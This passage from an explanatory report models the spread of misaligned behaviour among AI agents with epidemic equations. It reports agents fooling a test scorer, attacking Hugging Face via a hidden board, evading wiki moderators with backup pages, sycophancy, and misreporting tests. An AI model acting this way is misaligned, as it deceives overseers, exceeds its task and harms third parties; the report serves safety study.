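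Results on newer models support the point about storage. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, tested 11 models, including Claude Fable 5. They gave an agent a harmful goal but withheld the tool or permission it needed to carry out the goal. They then passed only that agent's memory to a second agent, which had ordinary instructions and an unrelated task but worked in a setting where the harmful action was possible. The second agent carried out the goal in 58% of runs. When the first agent's instructions described only what it cared about, without naming a goal or telling it to save anything, the figure was 18%, and every model showed the behaviour in at least one scenario.

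Das and colleagues also removed the memory tool. The first agents then wrote the goal to an ordinary file in 74% of sessions, but the second agent acted on it in only 11% of runs. With the memory tool, the second agent acted on the goal in 71% of runs for the same combinations of model and scenario. As in the chains, text that the software loaded automatically had far more influence than text an agent had to find for itself.

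Some stored goals survived 100 sessions of unrelated work. Such a delay changes when a behaviour spreads, but it doesn't reduce R0 as long as the file remains. Weaker models also passed goals to more capable ones. The 58% figure is not an estimate of R0, because the second agent only had to carry out the goal, not pass it to a third.

### What survives several hops

The SIR model assumes that every carrier passes on the same thing. But in some of the chains that Papadopoulos and colleagues ran, the share of agents recruited held steady while agreement with the original ideology, measured by questioning the agents, fell. For example, a message about American dominance turned into one about the agents' dependence on the Linux machines they ran on.

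The researchers found two reasons why messages lost content as they passed between agents. Agents merged the new message with their existing default instructions, and each agent retold the message in its own words, often making it more palatable to the next agent. Messages that agents copied word for word kept their content much better. *Share-Borne AI Virus* also reports that copies degraded at every hop because agents summarised, paraphrased or left parts out.

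Because of drift, a spread can have two reproduction numbers, one for the original idea and one for all versions together. Suppose each carrier recruits two others, but only 40% of those recruits receive the original intact. Counting all versions, the reproduction number is 2, and the number of carriers doubles with each generation. The original has a reproduction number of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and dies out. Counting every carrier could therefore lead an operator to overestimate the danger from one particular behaviour, but it is the right measure if the worry is that agents will waste time on any self-spreading message.

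Changes can also make a message more contagious. The researchers ran the four actions through chains of 20 hops, then tested the surviving versions on new agents, and some recruited better than the originals. The researchers had deleted all the agents' other files between hops to simplify the comparison, so the test doesn't show how fast this would happen elsewhere, but it does show that q can rise as well as fall during a spread.

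None of this carried over to a social network. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a replica of Moltbook, filled it with posts by other agents, and required each message to spread through posts that new agents read. Their search found posts that recruited a first agent, but none that recruited a second agent through the first one's posts, even when the content was harmless and the agents had blank core instructions. Agents distrusted the posts they read, and the first agent's post mixed the message with the surrounding philosophical discussion until too little of it was left. The one partial success used a conventional program to overwrite the agent's instructions, so the agent did not have to accept the message. A single post can reach thousands of readers, but a high contact rate does not sustain the spread when the first agent's posts never recruit a second agent.

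Results from the real Moltbook were similar. Among about 700,000 posts that remained after removing a large spam campaign, the researchers identified roughly 2,000 in which some 400 authors tried to start something self-spreading. Several of these attempts produced bursts of similar posts. In the most prominent case, seven accounts posting in step wrote most of the posts. Some other agents did what the seven asked, but most stopped soon after the seven did. Only one cluster, around a mock religion, continued after its main author stopped, though not for long, and its fame among people may explain some of that activity. A rising curve of posts can thus resemble spread from agent to agent when it comes from a handful of accounts under common control and hardly anything spreads beyond the agents that respond to them directly.

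### Influence that falls short of adoption

In a compartment model an agent either has the behaviour or doesn't, but some influence between agents is a matter of degree. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, studied subliminal prompting, in which text with no apparent connection to a subject changes a model's responses about that subject. They instructed the first of six agents to favour a number that the model associated with a certain animal, and let the agents talk in a chain. They discarded the few conversations that named the animal. Afterwards they asked every agent for its favourite animal.

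With lions as the target, the first agent named the animal about 20 times as often, on average, as after a conversation about a random number. The second named it about six times as often, and the last about twice as often. Across ten animals, the effect was statistically significant in nine or ten cases for each of the first three agents and in three cases for the sixth. The comparison with random numbers matters because talking about any number could shift the answers a great deal, so the increases look enormous when the baseline is a model that had held no conversation.

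Weckbecker and colleagues also tried to make agents less truthful in this way, using a quiz about common misconceptions. The gap between the most and least favourable numbers was 1.8 percentage points for the first agent and 1.3 for the third. This effect is small, and it was measured in small models of seven and eight billion parameters. The associations also differ between models, so the bias should fade when a message reaches an agent that runs on a different model. A single q can't describe an influence that weakens at each hop, so a modeller would have to track its strength. If the influence keeps weakening, it dies out regardless of how many agents receive the messages.

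Gradual change also appears in games. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had three agents play more than 3,500 games in which each player could cooperate or exploit the others. Before and after play, the agents answered yes-or-no questions that measured 12 traits. The table shows the change in one trait, Machiavellianism, for an agent with standard instructions. In the mixed games, one opponent was told to win by any means, including lying, and the other was told to value cooperation.

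| Model | Three standard players | Mixed players |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +14 points | +25 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +6 points | +36 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +1 point |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −9 points | −8 points |

Contagion can explain only part of the change. DeepSeek agents moved 14 points even when no agent in the game had malicious instructions, presumably because the game rewards exploitation. The extra 11 points in games where some agents had malicious instructions are a better measure of contagion. The extra is 30 points for Llama and negligible for the other two models. Repeating the agent's instructions before every reply increased the total change to +38 points for DeepSeek and +45 for Llama. Reminders that also stated the model's own cooperative traits kept both models close to where they started.

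Chang and colleagues measured answers to a questionnaire within the same conversation. They did not test whether the agents would behave differently in a later session or influence anyone else, so the games provide evidence only about acceptance, not the later steps. Testing agents one at a time would miss even acceptance. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) found that security alerts that a lone agent judged almost identically could have very different outcomes in a group where a few members kept pushing for one answer.

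### Behaviour that starts without a carrier

The DeepSeek agents that drifted with no malicious player present are a mild case of spontaneous onset, which the SIR equations leave out. Wu and colleagues include it in their model as p, the probability that a session turns unsafe at a single decision without an example to follow. Over M independent decisions, the probability of at least one such start is 1 − (1 − p)^M, and the expected number of starts is pM.

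Suppose each of the 10,000 agents in the worked example makes 100 decisions a day, or a million in total, and p is 0.00001. About ten agents a day will begin to misreport tests on their own. The chance that none do on a given day is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000.

The outcome of those ten starts depends on R0. If R0 is 0.5, there are about 20 new carriers a day at the company, half of them recruits. If R0 is 2, each start has an even chance of dying out, but the chance that all ten die out is about one in a thousand, so the behaviour would almost certainly take off within a day or two. Making agents ten times less likely to start the behaviour would leave one start a day, which would delay the outbreak by days but would not change the threshold.

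A probability this small is very hard to measure. In the Tencent benchmark, three of the four models did no harm on 20 legitimate tasks. Wu and colleagues calculate that a true rate as high as 13.9% would be consistent with this result. If each task counts as one decision, a million decisions a day could produce between 0 and 139,000 starts. Showing with the same confidence that p is below 0.00001 would take about 300,000 decisions without harm.

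The calculation also assumes that cases start independently, but Wu and colleagues point out that shared prompts and model versions can make them cluster. An average of ten a day might come from weeks with few cases, followed by several hundred on the morning after a careless change to the instructions all the systems share.

Hill, Rand and colleagues (2010), in *Infectious Disease Modeling of Social Contagion in Networks*, worked out what a steady supply of such cases does to an epidemic model. They started from the SIS model, in which recovered members become susceptible again at once, and added a constant rate ε at which susceptible members take up the behaviour without any contact. They named the result the SISa model, with the "a" for automatic. In shares of the population,

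dI/dt = βSI + εS − γI, with S = 1 − I.

The middle term is the new one. When there are no carriers, βSI is zero but εS isn't, so the number of carriers can't stay at zero. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the level at which it settles:

I = [β − γ − ε + √((β − γ − ε)² + 4βε)] / 2β.

In the worked example, 100 decisions a day at p = 0.00001 make ε = 0.001 a day. Keeping the recovery rate at 0.2 a day and varying β gives the following long-run numbers of carriers among the 10,000 agents:

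| β/γ | No spontaneous onset | Onset of 0.1% a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 98 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 363 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 683 |
| 1.1 | 909 | 1,232 |
| 1.5 | 3,333 | 3,398 |
| 2.0 | 5,000 | 5,025 |

Without spontaneous onset, the behaviour dies out if the ratio is 1 or less and persists if it is higher. Adding spontaneous onset removes this threshold, so the number of carriers rises smoothly as the ratio passes 1. Hill and colleagues note that R0 no longer has an obvious definition in this model, because the behaviour becomes established at any transmission rate. Spontaneous onset has the most effect near a ratio of 1. At a ratio of 2, it adds only 25 carriers, because transmission supplies nearly all the new cases.

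If recovery is permanent, as in the original example, onset also affects the final size. With R0 = 2, ten starts a day bring the peak forward by about 20 days, to around day 25. When the wave ends, about 2,000 agents have not yet misreported tests. They then start one by one, half of them within about two years, until every agent in the company has done so at some point. The formula's 79.7% therefore covers only the agents that misreport tests during the wave.

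Separating onset from transmission requires knowing who was in contact with whom. Hill and colleagues did this for obesity, using decades of medical examinations from Framingham, Massachusetts, and records of the participants' friends, relatives, neighbours and co-workers. They measured how the chance of becoming obese between examinations varied with the number of obese contacts a person had. They estimated onset from the chance for someone with no obese contacts, about 2% a year, and transmission from the half a percentage point that each obese contact added.

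The same comparison would work on an operator's logs. In the worked example, an agent that hears from no carriers starts misreporting tests with a probability of 0.1% a day, and one message from a carrier adds about 20 percentage points. That difference would be easy to see. The results can still be misleading if something affects connected agents at the same time. If an operator gives a whole team new instructions one morning and its members all begin to skip their tests, the agents with the most carriers among their contacts will also be the most likely to start, even if no agent influenced another.

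## Who is exposed to whom: random mixing, networks and shared message boards

Under mass action, each message a carrier sends is equally likely to reach any of the 10,000 agents in the worked example. Newman (2002), in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*, calls such a population "fully mixed" and explains that modellers assume this mainly so that they can write down differential equations. Some simulations satisfy the assumption by design, because they pair agents at random in every round, but deployed agents usually talk only to the few others their work involves.

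### What changes when contacts are fixed

In a pipeline, each agent hands its work to the next. For example, one agent plans a program, another writes it and a third reviews it. If the rates are the same as before, a carrier makes 0.4 convincing exposures a day and recovers at a rate of 0.2 a day, which would give R0 = 2 under mass action. In the pipeline, however, all its exposures go to the same successor, and those after the first convincing one have no effect. The carrier converts its successor before recovering with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or two-thirds. In a long pipeline, the spread therefore stops after an average of three carriers, including the first. The chance that it gets from the first agent to the tenth is (2/3)⁹, or 2.6%.

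An isolated team of six can never produce more than six carriers, however persuasive they are. The behaviour spreads further only if carriers convert agents in other teams. Even if all six members become carriers, the team starts fewer than one new outbreak on average when each carrier converts, on average, less than one-sixth of an outside agent. At an adoption probability of 0.2, this happens when each carrier has fewer than 0.83 outside exposures. The behaviour therefore can't keep spreading from team to team if more than about 92% of a carrier's ten exposures are within its own team.

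Many agents fall between these cases. They have a fixed set of contacts, who have other contacts in turn. Suppose every agent has k contacts, chosen at random from the 10,000, and divides its messages equally among them. Each contact then receives convincing exposures at a rate of 0.4/k a day. The adoption probability per link, T, is the chance that a carrier converts a particular susceptible contact at any time before it recovers:

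T = (0.4/k) / (0.4/k + 0.2) = 2/(k + 2).

T differs from q, the chance that a single exposure succeeds, because a link can carry many exposures or none. A new carrier has only k − 1 contacts left to convert, since it picked up the behaviour from one of them. R0 is therefore (k − 1)T.

| Contacts per agent | R0 | Final size |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.80 | dies out |
| 4 | 1.00 | dies out |
| 5 | 1.14 | 37% |
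| 10 | 1.50 | 67% |
| 20 | 1.73 | 75% |
| 100 | 1.94 | 79% |
| Random mixing | 2.00 | 80% |

Carriers in every row send the same number of equally convincing messages. With four contacts or fewer, too many of those messages go to agents that already have the habit for it to spread. With 20 contacts, mass action is a reasonable approximation, but for agents in small teams it can be wrong about whether the behaviour spreads at all. The table also tends to overstate spread in such teams, because it assumes randomly chosen contacts, who are rarely in contact with one another. Teammates usually are, so even more messages go to agents that already have the habit, although overlapping contacts can help a behaviour that needs several exposures.

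### When a few agents have most of the links

On real networks, the number of links also varies between agents, sometimes enormously. An orchestrator may message every worker in a company, while most workers message only a few colleagues. This variation can make the epidemic threshold far lower than an estimate based on the average number of links.

The reason is that a spreading behaviour doesn't reach agents at random. An agent with 1,000 links is at the end of 100 times as many links as an agent with ten, so a behaviour that travels along links arrives there 100 times as often. Let P(k) be the share of agents with k links, and let ⟨k⟩ and ⟨k²⟩ be the averages of k and k² over all agents. A randomly chosen link leads to an agent with k links with probability kP(k)/⟨k⟩. That agent has k − 1 other links along which it can pass the behaviour on. The average number of onward links is therefore

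Σ (k − 1) × kP(k)/⟨k⟩ = (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩.

Each onward link converts another agent with probability T, so

R0 = T(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩.

Setting R0 to 1 gives the epidemic threshold for the adoption probability per link:

T = ⟨k⟩ / (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩).

Newman obtained this result for large networks in which each member has a set number of links but the links are otherwise random. The derivation assumed that whether a carrier converts one contact is independent of whether it converts another. But both depend on how long the carrier stays active, so a carrier that stays active for a long time is likely to convert several contacts, and one that recovers quickly may convert none. *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks* corrects this and finds that the threshold and the final size stay the same.

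The formula is still used for misinformation. *A Network Science Perspective on Evaluating Deep Graph Generative Models* (2026) uses it to choose infection rates high enough for an outbreak in SIR simulations on real networks. The rate in those simulations is the infection rate per link divided by the recovery rate. This ratio is close to T when both are small.

Suppose now that 99% of agents have ten links each and 1% are hubs with 1,000. Then

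⟨k⟩ = 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 19.9

⟨k²⟩ = 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,099

and the threshold is 19.9/10,079, or about 0.002. In a network with the same average whose links join pairs of agents purely at random, ⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩ equals ⟨k⟩², so the threshold is 1/19.9, or about 0.05. The hubs lower it by a factor of 25. They are only one agent in a hundred, but half of all links lead to them, and a hub that becomes a carrier has 999 other agents to convert.

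The figure of 0.002 assumes a very large network. A network of 10,000 agents would have only 100 hubs, but random linking would give each hub about 500 links to the other 99. If any two agents can share at most one link, most of a hub's links must go to ordinary agents instead. The threshold then rises to about 0.007, which is still only a seventh of the value without hubs.

Hubs make it easier for a behaviour to start, but they don't necessarily help it reach more agents. These are approximate final sizes for 10,000 agents, if the behaviour takes off:

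| Adoption probability per link | With 100 hubs | Random links, same average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7% | dies out |
| 0.03 | 25% | dies out |
| 0.1 | 64% | 79% |

In the first row, the behaviour reaches about 70 of the 100 hubs but only 6% of the other agents. In the last row, the network with hubs has the smaller outbreak, even though nearly every hub is a carrier at some point. An ordinary agent in that network has only ten links, and about a third of these agents resist the behaviour on all ten. Without hubs, the typical agent has 20 links, so fewer avoid the behaviour.

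In simulations that *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) describes, an infection reaches the hubs first, then members with progressively fewer links. An operator looking for early signs of a behaviour could therefore start with the most connected agents. Warning those agents is even more effective. In the example, about nine of an ordinary agent's ten links lead to hubs. If warnings made all 100 hubs immune, the other agents would have fewer than one usable link each on average. That is too few to connect them into anything larger than small groups, so the behaviour couldn't spread widely even if every exposure succeeded.

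### Does Moltbook have a threshold?

A February 2026 study of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, concluded that the network has no epidemic threshold. The current version, *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* by De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), covers about four million posts and keeps the claim. It argues that misinformation can persist on Moltbook indefinitely and reach the whole population through hubs because engagement there is "scale-free". A network is scale-free if the share of members with k links falls as a power of k. With an exponent between 2 and 3, very large hubs are common enough that ⟨k²⟩ keeps growing as the network grows, so the calculated threshold tends to zero.

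The argument depends on *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001), which addresses a puzzle about computer viruses. Some types survived for more than a year on average, although anti-virus software was usually available within weeks, yet never infected more than a tiny fraction of computers. In the usual models, that happens only if the spreading rate is just above the threshold, and it was implausible that every virus had such a rate.

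Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani used the SIS model, in which a recovered computer can catch the virus again at once. They ran it on artificial networks of 1,000 to 8.5 million members, built by linking each new member to three existing ones, with a preference for those that already had many links. The simulations began with half the members infected and showed no threshold. An approximate calculation for an infinitely large network agreed. According to *Epidemic processes in complex networks*, Mountford and colleagues strengthened this result in 2013 by proving that, at any spreading rate above zero, an SIS infection on large networks of this kind survives for a time that grows exponentially with the number of members.

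But in the 2001 model, an infection that persists can still be very rare. If λ is the infection rate per link divided by the recovery rate, the share infected at any time is approximately

2 exp(−1/(3λ)) when λ is small.

At λ = 0.1 this gives 7% of members infected, and at λ = 0.05 only 0.25%. If every member had the average of six links, the threshold would be about 0.17, and both infections would die out. So the hubs let weak infections persist, but only at a low level. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani used this to explain the computer viruses, and presented the low level of infection as the good news that offsets the lack of a threshold.

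A year later, in *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks* (2002), they showed that any finite network does have a threshold, because its largest hub can have only a limited number of links. Their formula gives a threshold of about 0.07 for 10,000 members on the kind of network they had simulated. That is less than half the value for equal links, but still high enough that the weaker of the two infections above would die out. With an exponent of 2.5, hubs are larger and the threshold for 10,000 members is close to a tenth of the equal-links value. Ignoring hubs would therefore seriously overestimate the threshold even in a small network.

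The choice of SIS also matters. The SIR model has the same sort of threshold on a network, so a weak behaviour can take off in that model too, but the behaviour can't persist indefinitely in a fixed population because recovered agents stay recovered.

De Marzo and colleagues fitted power laws to Moltbook's comments per post, posts per community and subscribers per community, but none of these is k, the number of agents that each agent exposes. Over the full eight months, a lognormal distribution, or a power law that falls off sharply at large values, fitted comments per post better than a pure power law. If k followed either distribution, ⟨k²⟩ would stay finite however large the network became, so even an infinite network would have a threshold.

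A network of who commented on whom is closer to what the formula requires. Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues built one for 39,924 Moltbook accounts in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks* (2026). An agent that comments on a post has presumably read it, so the number of accounts that commented on an author is a minimum for how many agents that author exposed. The median was 6, the mean 14.43 and the maximum 1,031. They concluded that the network is very unequal but not strictly scale-free.

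The threshold can't be lower than 1/1,031, or about 0.001, because no author exposed more than 1,031 commenters and so a new carrier can't expose more than that on average. It would be that low only if nearly all exposures led to the most widely read authors. If reading others and being read were unrelated, a new carrier would expose 14.43 agents on average and the threshold would be about 0.07.

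Evidence from Moltbook's first 12 days favours the higher figure. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) found that only about 1% of commenting relationships ran in both directions. The accounts that commented most widely were also different from those that attracted the comments. A popular author that seldom reads anyone else can infect a large audience but is hard to infect. If it starts a behaviour itself, it exposes many agents at once, but few of them have an audience of their own.

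Neither network includes agents that read without commenting, so the true threshold could be lower than these estimates. But a network built from weeks of comments combines links that never existed at the same time. Price and colleagues found that the median account was visibly active for two and a half minutes, and De Marzo and colleagues found that most posts stop attracting comments within hours. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than 90%.

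A low threshold matters only if T is above it, and T may be close to zero for posts. Papadopoulos and colleagues could not get a message past its first recipient on their replica of Moltbook. The stories that spread widely on Moltbook itself aren't good evidence that T is higher, because Li (2026) compared the timing of posts with the agents' regular waking schedule and concluded that people had driven most of the viral narratives.

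Moltbook therefore does have a threshold, probably a low one, and there is little sign that self-spreading posts exceed it. The study's concern about hubs is still reasonable. Sodano and colleagues found that removing accounts at random had little effect on the network, but removing the most connected ones broke it up. An attacker who controlled those accounts would reach a large audience even if no other account passed the message on.

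### Adding a message board to the equations

On a site like Moltbook, an agent can read a post long after its author has stopped running. A network of contacts describes this kind of exposure badly because the two agents never meet. Epidemiologists face a similar problem with diseases such as cholera, which people catch from water that others have contaminated. They add a compartment to the model for the contaminated water, and a model of a message board can include one for the posts.

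Let W be the amount of material on the board that promotes the behaviour, measured in posts per agent. Carriers write posts, and posts disappear or lose their readers:

dW/dt = ξI − δW

Here ξ is the number of posts a carrier writes per day, and δ is the rate at which posts are lost, so an average post lasts 1/δ days. Susceptible agents can now become carriers by reading the board as well as by hearing from a carrier directly:

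dS/dt = −βSI − β_W SW

dI/dt = βSI + β_W SW − γI

The new rate, β_W, is the number of agents that one post converts per day when all of them are susceptible. The equation for R stays the same.

R0 follows from adding up what one carrier does. It lasts 1/γ days and converts β/γ agents directly. In that time it also writes ξ/γ posts, each of which lasts 1/δ days and converts β_W agents a day. So

R0 = β/γ + ξβ_W/(γδ).

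Suppose the company in the worked example cuts direct messages between agents by three quarters, so that β falls from 0.4 to 0.1. If agents could influence each other only through these messages, R0 would be 0.5 and the habit of misreporting tests would die out. But the agents also share a notes page, where each carrier writes one post a day recommending the habit. A post stays up for ten days on average and converts 0.03 agents a day, or 0.3 agents in total. A carrier writes five posts while it has the habit, which adds 1.5 to R0 and brings it back to 2.

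The final size is again 79.7%, because the final-size relation still holds if the board eventually empties. But the spread is slower. The number of carriers doubles every 9.5 days instead of every 3.5, because a conversion may now come from a week-old post. An operator who watched only direct messages would find a reproduction number of 0.5 and might conclude that the company was safe.

Curing carriers sooner reduces both parts of R0, while deleting posts sooner reduces only the board's part. In this example, faster deletion is still enough to prevent an outbreak. Cutting the average life of a post from ten days to two lowers the board's part to 0.3 and R0 to 0.8. R0 stays below 1 as long as the average post lasts less than about three and a third days.

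The board matters most when nobody deletes anything. As δ approaches zero, R0 grows without limit, because every post keeps converting agents as long as susceptible ones remain. Shutting down every carrier then doesn't stop the spread, because with I = 0 and δ = 0, W stays constant and β_W SW is still above zero. If the company shuts down every carrier but leaves 100 posts on the page, and then starts 10,000 new agents, about three of them take up the habit on the first day, whether the page has been idle for a day or a year. If posts last ten days on average, about five of the 100 would be left after a month.

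Two features of real boards limit this result. First, an agent can read only so much, so doubling the posts on a crowded board won't double the conversions. The equations ignore this, because each post converts agents at a rate that doesn't depend on how many other posts there are. Second, posts may get less attention as they age, even if nobody deletes them. De Marzo and colleagues found that a ten-hour-old post on Moltbook receives comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. This decline is faster than a constant δ would produce at first and slower later. Agents that search for something specific may still find a post that no feed would show them.

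### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI set up such a board themselves and used it to organise an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' messages and reasoning: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), contains some of the best data so far on a harmful behaviour taking hold among many AI agents.

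On July 8, OpenAI started tests that launched tens of thousands of agents on several models. The tests came from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been given one of these. While looking, they noticed traces of other agents in a system that all the agents used to install software. That evening, one agent started a message board there.

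Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found the board and sent over a thousand messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had taken part and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. In most of the early projects, agents tried to fool the program that scored the tests. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects, because the agents hoped to find information there about how the scoring worked. On July 11, after one agent had found a way in and another had confirmed it on the board, hundreds dropped other projects to join the attack. About 700 took part altogether. Of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack, more than 90% joined quickly.

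Exposure followed by adoption fits the reservoir model well. Agents found the board, read about the attack and then took part, often soon after arriving, without needing to meet the agents that had started it. One agent that arrived ten hours after the board began received a file of research on cheating from the founder and became its main coordinator. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group's research on cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. So the board changed what they did, at least in that they would not have known about the attack without it.

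It is much harder to say what R0 was. The final-size relation gives R0 = −ln(1 − z)/z, where z is the share of the population that became carriers, and the answer depends on which population one chooses:

| Population | Carriers | Share | Implied R0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents launched (taken as 20,000) | 1,200 on the board | 6% | 1.03 |
| All agents on the board | 700 in the attack | 58% | 1.5 |
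| Agents on the board at the height of the attack | more than 90% of 533 | 90% | 2.6 |

In the first row, the behaviour is using the board, and in the others it is joining the attack. None of these R0 values is very reliable, because the incident violated several of the formula's assumptions.

The population wasn't closed, because OpenAI launched more sets of agents on July 10 and 11, and many of them joined the board. If "a few hours" means four, the number of agents on the board doubled about every 43 minutes at first. At that rate, it would have reached 1,200 a little over three hours later, but it took days and needed the new launches. A plausible reason is that most of the agents then running that had any reason to look for the board joined it quickly. Fitting a curve to the total would therefore confuse the effect of OpenAI's launch schedule with transmission.

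The agents weren't equally susceptible either. Those with impossible tasks had a strong reason to cheat before they met any other agents, and those with solvable tasks had less reason. Searching for a way to cheat was therefore partly spontaneous, and perhaps the idea of a message board was too. Wijk and colleagues mention in their footnotes that agents had set up a different, less popular board about five hours before the main one, but do not say whether the main board's founder knew about it.

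Shared motives make it hard to tell how much of the behaviour the board caused. Many agents ran on the same model, faced the same obstacle and wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. Such agents might try similar things even without contact. The attack clearly depended on information from the board, but an agent already looking for a way to fool the scorer may have needed only that information, without any persuasion. In that case, the 90% figure is the share of agents that take up a useful opportunity when they learn of it, and it would be wrong to use it as q for agents without such a problem to solve.

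Some recruitment did look more like persuasion. The main coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and appointed some agents as recruiters. The recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. A next-generation matrix with separate entries for coordinators and other agents would describe this better than a single R0, but it would still not capture how the coordinator chose whom to approach.

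The attack also ended in a way that the SIR model does not represent, because many agents left the population without becoming immune. Early on July 12, a large number of agents' runs ended at the same time, including those of all the central coordinators that the investigators had identified. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. The remaining agents also had less reason to continue, because the search at Hugging Face had produced little that helped with the scorer.

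A model of the incident would need to include launches and endings. If S and I are now numbers of agents, Λ is the number of relevant agents launched per day and μ is the rate at which runs end, then

dS/dt = Λ − β_W SW − μS

dI/dt = β_W SW − μI

with the equation for W as before. Direct contact is missing because the agents could communicate only through what they stored. The rate μ removes carriers but has no effect on W. Ending every run would therefore leave the board ready for the next launch, and only deleting it or cutting off access would prevent new exposures. The investigation doesn't test this prediction, because the period it covers ends on July 13.

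Fitting even this model would require data on agents that never found the board. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, and their analysis includes only agents that came to the board at some point. They also had to rely on AI systems, which were often unreliable, for much of the reading. Measuring the effect of exposure would require comparing agents that found the board with agents that did not, using the same model and the same impossible task.

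A second case shows that carriers can also interfere with δ. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, Willison (2026) describes how OpenAI agents working on web research tasks began leaving answers for one another in May 2026 on DSEWiki, a disused German wiki for software developers. A moderator cleaned up the pages on June 2. Two weeks later, the agents' activity surged to about 13,000 edits in a week. When the agents noticed that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning with "ZZZ". Activity fell to zero on June 22, presumably because OpenAI had stopped the agents, but another burst of edits followed on July 1 and 2.

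The reservoir model predicts the return after each quiet period if some pages survive. But a page can convert only agents that find it, and nobody has established how so many agents came to the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that they may not have found it independently. The agents were apparently still in training, and training may have rewarded using the wiki until knowledge of it became part of the model. New copies would then have started with that knowledge, even if the moderator had deleted every page.

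## Changes to model weights that reach many copies at once

If training taught OpenAI's agents to use the wiki, as Willison suggests, they didn't need to learn the habit from one another. Copies with the same weights can't infect each other with a trained-in behaviour, because they all gain it when the developer installs the new weights and lose it when the developer restores the old ones.

### An outbreak without contact

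Suppose the 10,000 agents in the worked example begin to misreport tests because of a new version of their model. Let u be the share of agents running the new version, and a the chance that an agent on that version has the habit. The share of carriers is then I = au, and as long as a stays the same,

dI/dt = a × du/dt.

Neither S nor I appears on the right-hand side. The number of carriers therefore rises at the rate the developer installs the new version, regardless of how many carriers there already are. Blocking every message between agents would not change that rate. If the developer switches all the agents at once, I jumps from 0 to a. Rolling back to the old version returns I to 0.

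Some results from the SIR model fail when an update changes many copies at once. With R0 = 2, making half of 10,000 agents immune would normally protect the other half too, but an update turns the other 5,000 into carriers anyway. Estimates of R0 from the growth curve are also wrong. If an update takes the number of carriers from one to 10,000 in a day, the growth rate r is 9.2 a day, and with γ = 0.2 a day the formula R0 = 1 + r/γ gives 47, even though no carrier has converted anyone.

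### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was "overly flattering or agreeable" (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

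The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that every conversation starts with. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. In the equation, the rollout raised u, the new prompt lowered a, and the rollback returned u to zero.

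The table applies this schedule to the 10,000 agents, assuming that every agent on the new version has the habit, that the rollout and the rollback each proceed at a steady pace over one day, and that nobody changes the prompt.

| | Spread by contact, R0 = 2 | Update on the GPT-4o schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers after one day | about 1 | 10,000 |
| Carriers after five days | about 3 | 0 |
| Most carriers at once | 1,534, on day 45 | 10,000, from day 1 to day 4 |
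| Agents ever affected | 7,968 | 10,000 |
| Total time spent as carriers | 39,800 agent-days | 40,000 agent-days |

The two outbreaks involve almost the same amount of misreporting, but the one that spreads by contact takes months, and an operator who catches it on day 20 has only about 50 carriers to deal with. Because an update changes many copies at once, the best chance to prevent harm is before release.

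OpenAI missed that chance. Its early assessment was that several changes, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data, had each looked beneficial but together made the model sycophantic. One change rewarded the model in training for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreement. OpenAI believes the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

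A rollback removes only what is in the weights. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 agents had written the habit of misreporting tests into their memory files before the rollback. If the habit can also spread by contact with R0 = 2, an ordinary epidemic follows, starting with 500 carriers instead of one. The chance that all 500 chains of transmission die out early is negligible. The number of carriers peaks at roughly 1,790 after about 13 days, and about 8,130 agents have the habit at some point after the rollback.

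### Learning from another model's outputs

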